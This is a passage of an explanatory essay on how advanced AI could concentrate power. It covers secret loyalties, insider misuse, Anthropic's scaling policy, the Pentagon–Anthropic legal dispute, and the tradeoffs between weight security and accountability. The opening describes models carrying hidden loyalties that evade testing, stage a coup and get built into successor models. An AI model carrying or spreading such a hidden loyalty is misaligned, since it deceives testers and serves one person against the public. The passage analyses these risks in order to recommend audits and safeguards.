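In another scenario, the head of an AI project builds *secret loyalties* into its models. Military robots might pass every security test, enter service and later carry out a coup for the person who had them trained. Testers would struggle to find a loyalty that affected behavior only in rare circumstances. If models did most of the research on their successors, they could build the same loyalty into them.

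A small group in a company or government could also keep the best models to itself and use them for hacking, weapons development, persuasion and strategy, gaining power until it could take over. The group would need a large lead over everyone else. If others have an equivalent model within seven months, the group has little time, unless its model speeds up research enough to extend the lead.

None of the three routes requires theft, but all require far more capable models than today's, and the first two also require governments to hand over a great deal of work. The first and third would work with a model that simply obeys, so people who hold the misuse-only view have particular reason to take them seriously.

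Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups and to let independent groups test those refusals. Because a developer can retrain its own model as easily as a thief can, Davidson and colleagues also want auditors to look for secret loyalties in the models, training data and code. They recommend information security strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with models or secretly using versions without safeguards, and they want several independent parties to have access to the best capabilities. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

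### What Anthropic recommends for chief executives

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends that developers prevent even malicious insiders with the most access from becoming significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. Developers would probably need an internal usage policy, along with compartments, controls "and/or monitoring" to keep staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. *Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps this wording.

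The wording is weak because it is only a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. It also applies only at a high threshold. Version 3.4 sets that threshold at the point when models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The phrase "and/or" suggests that monitoring alone might be enough. The company would also write the usage policy that its own chief executive has to obey.

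Anthropic's plan for that threshold relies on its "eyes on everything" monitoring. The company has not promised to prevent its chief executive from using a model alone.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company made some measures industry-wide recommendations because a developer that adopted them alone might fall behind. That argument is fair for SL4 but weak for controls on the chief executive. Requiring a second person's approval before the chief executive uses an unrestricted model would add almost no burden. Most of the burden would come from dividing up the work of all the other researchers.

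Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the mention of the CEO but objected that Anthropic judges whether its own case for safety is strong enough. The CEO and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, though in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Mowshowitz acknowledged that letting a government judge instead would also be dangerous, because it could use a veto over new models as leverage.

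### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also hold weights lawfully, or have nearly as much freedom to use a model as a lawful holder does. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It also records that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these contractual limits and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with its models.

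In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept two of them.

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not limit it much. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

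Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. President Trump said the commander-in-chief and his appointees should decide how the military fights. The Pentagon later said it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models, citing the company's increasingly hostile conduct in the press.

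Both sides had a point about concentrated power. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that could decide which wars a country fights would be a danger of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe. But if a government accepts no outside limits, only the law constrains it, and the government has some influence over how the law is interpreted and enforced. Anthropic's two restrictions were also narrow, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company.

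Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The company refused, and the Pentagon applied the label under two laws.

The courts have disagreed about whether the government could apply the label. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access to deployed models. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.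 Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November.

The appeals court's majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk because of what it does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law targets "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon finds too restrictive. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, raises the same concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

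Courts may be a weak check on a government's use of AI when it matters most. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the supply-risk label on Anthropic, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges at the May hearing questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

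The dispute also complicates the advice to buy from several suppliers. Buying from several protects a government against a secret loyalty in one company's models, but it also lets the government drop any company that insists on limits. Hegseth used that argument. Limits on government use would be harder to avoid if legislation applied them to every supplier.

### What strong security costs

Strong security can make it easier for lawful holders to misuse the weights, because it reduces the number of witnesses. Limiting access to a few people is a sensible protection against theft. But if a laboratory cuts the number who understand what its best model is doing from ten to three, and each has an independent 20% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does falls from 89% to 49%. Three people are also easier to recruit into a conspiracy than ten.

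Weight security makes outside research harder, because independent researchers can usually only send prompts to a closed model, and the company can revoke their access. Prompting might never reveal a secret loyalty, so an auditor looking for one would want the weights, the training data and the code, which a secure laboratory guards most closely.

The highest levels of security also make laboratories depend on their government's security agencies, for instance to vet staff and warn of foreign spies. A company that relied on this help would find it harder to refuse the government's demands. The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret clearance. A government could threaten to withdraw such a clearance during a dispute over the government's use of a model.

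A more ordinary drawback is slower work. If 500 researchers each spend half an hour of an eight-hour day waiting for approvals, the company loses the work of about 31 people, which it can probably tolerate. Compartments may do more harm, because researchers who cannot discuss their work will repeat one another's mistakes.

### Can security and accountability go together?

Many of the measures that protect weights from theft can also limit misuse by those who hold them lawfully. A laboratory that requires two people to approve copying the weights can require the same before anyone runs an unrestricted version of the model. To restrain the chief executive, the second person has to be someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, perhaps an appointee of the board or an outside body. The laboratory can also log every use of unrestricted versions and keep the log where no executive can edit it.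 Outside auditors could read the log without having access to the weights.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, partly addresses this. Independent evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and have access to each company's most capable models. They would have to keep trade secrets confidential and protect any privileged access, but could publish their concerns. Companies would have to test their defences against insiders and give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and the law would forbid retaliation. The government could assign highly rated evaluators at random so that companies can't pick lenient ones.

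Under these proposals, evaluators would assess biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research, but the proposals leave out whether the company's own leaders could use a model to seize power. To assess that, evaluators would have to examine who can run unrestricted models and who would find out if they did, which requires little secret technical detail.

Security and accountability still sometimes conflict. A complete log of researchers' work would contain many of the laboratory's methods, so spies would want it. A laboratory can reduce the risk of theft by letting auditors read the log only on its premises. Software that searches for leakers can also find employees who are talking to a regulator, and a chief executive who controlled it could use it against critics. Military secrecy may keep out auditors without security clearances, even though a government's secret uses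 are among those that most need checking.

The hardest conflict is over how many independent parties should have the best models. If a laboratory gives two other bodies their own copies, no single chief executive has exclusive control, but thieves have three places to steal from. If each copy had an independent 20% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one would be 49% (1 − 0.8³). Giving the other bodies access through the laboratory's own servers avoids the extra copies but lets the chief executive cut them off.
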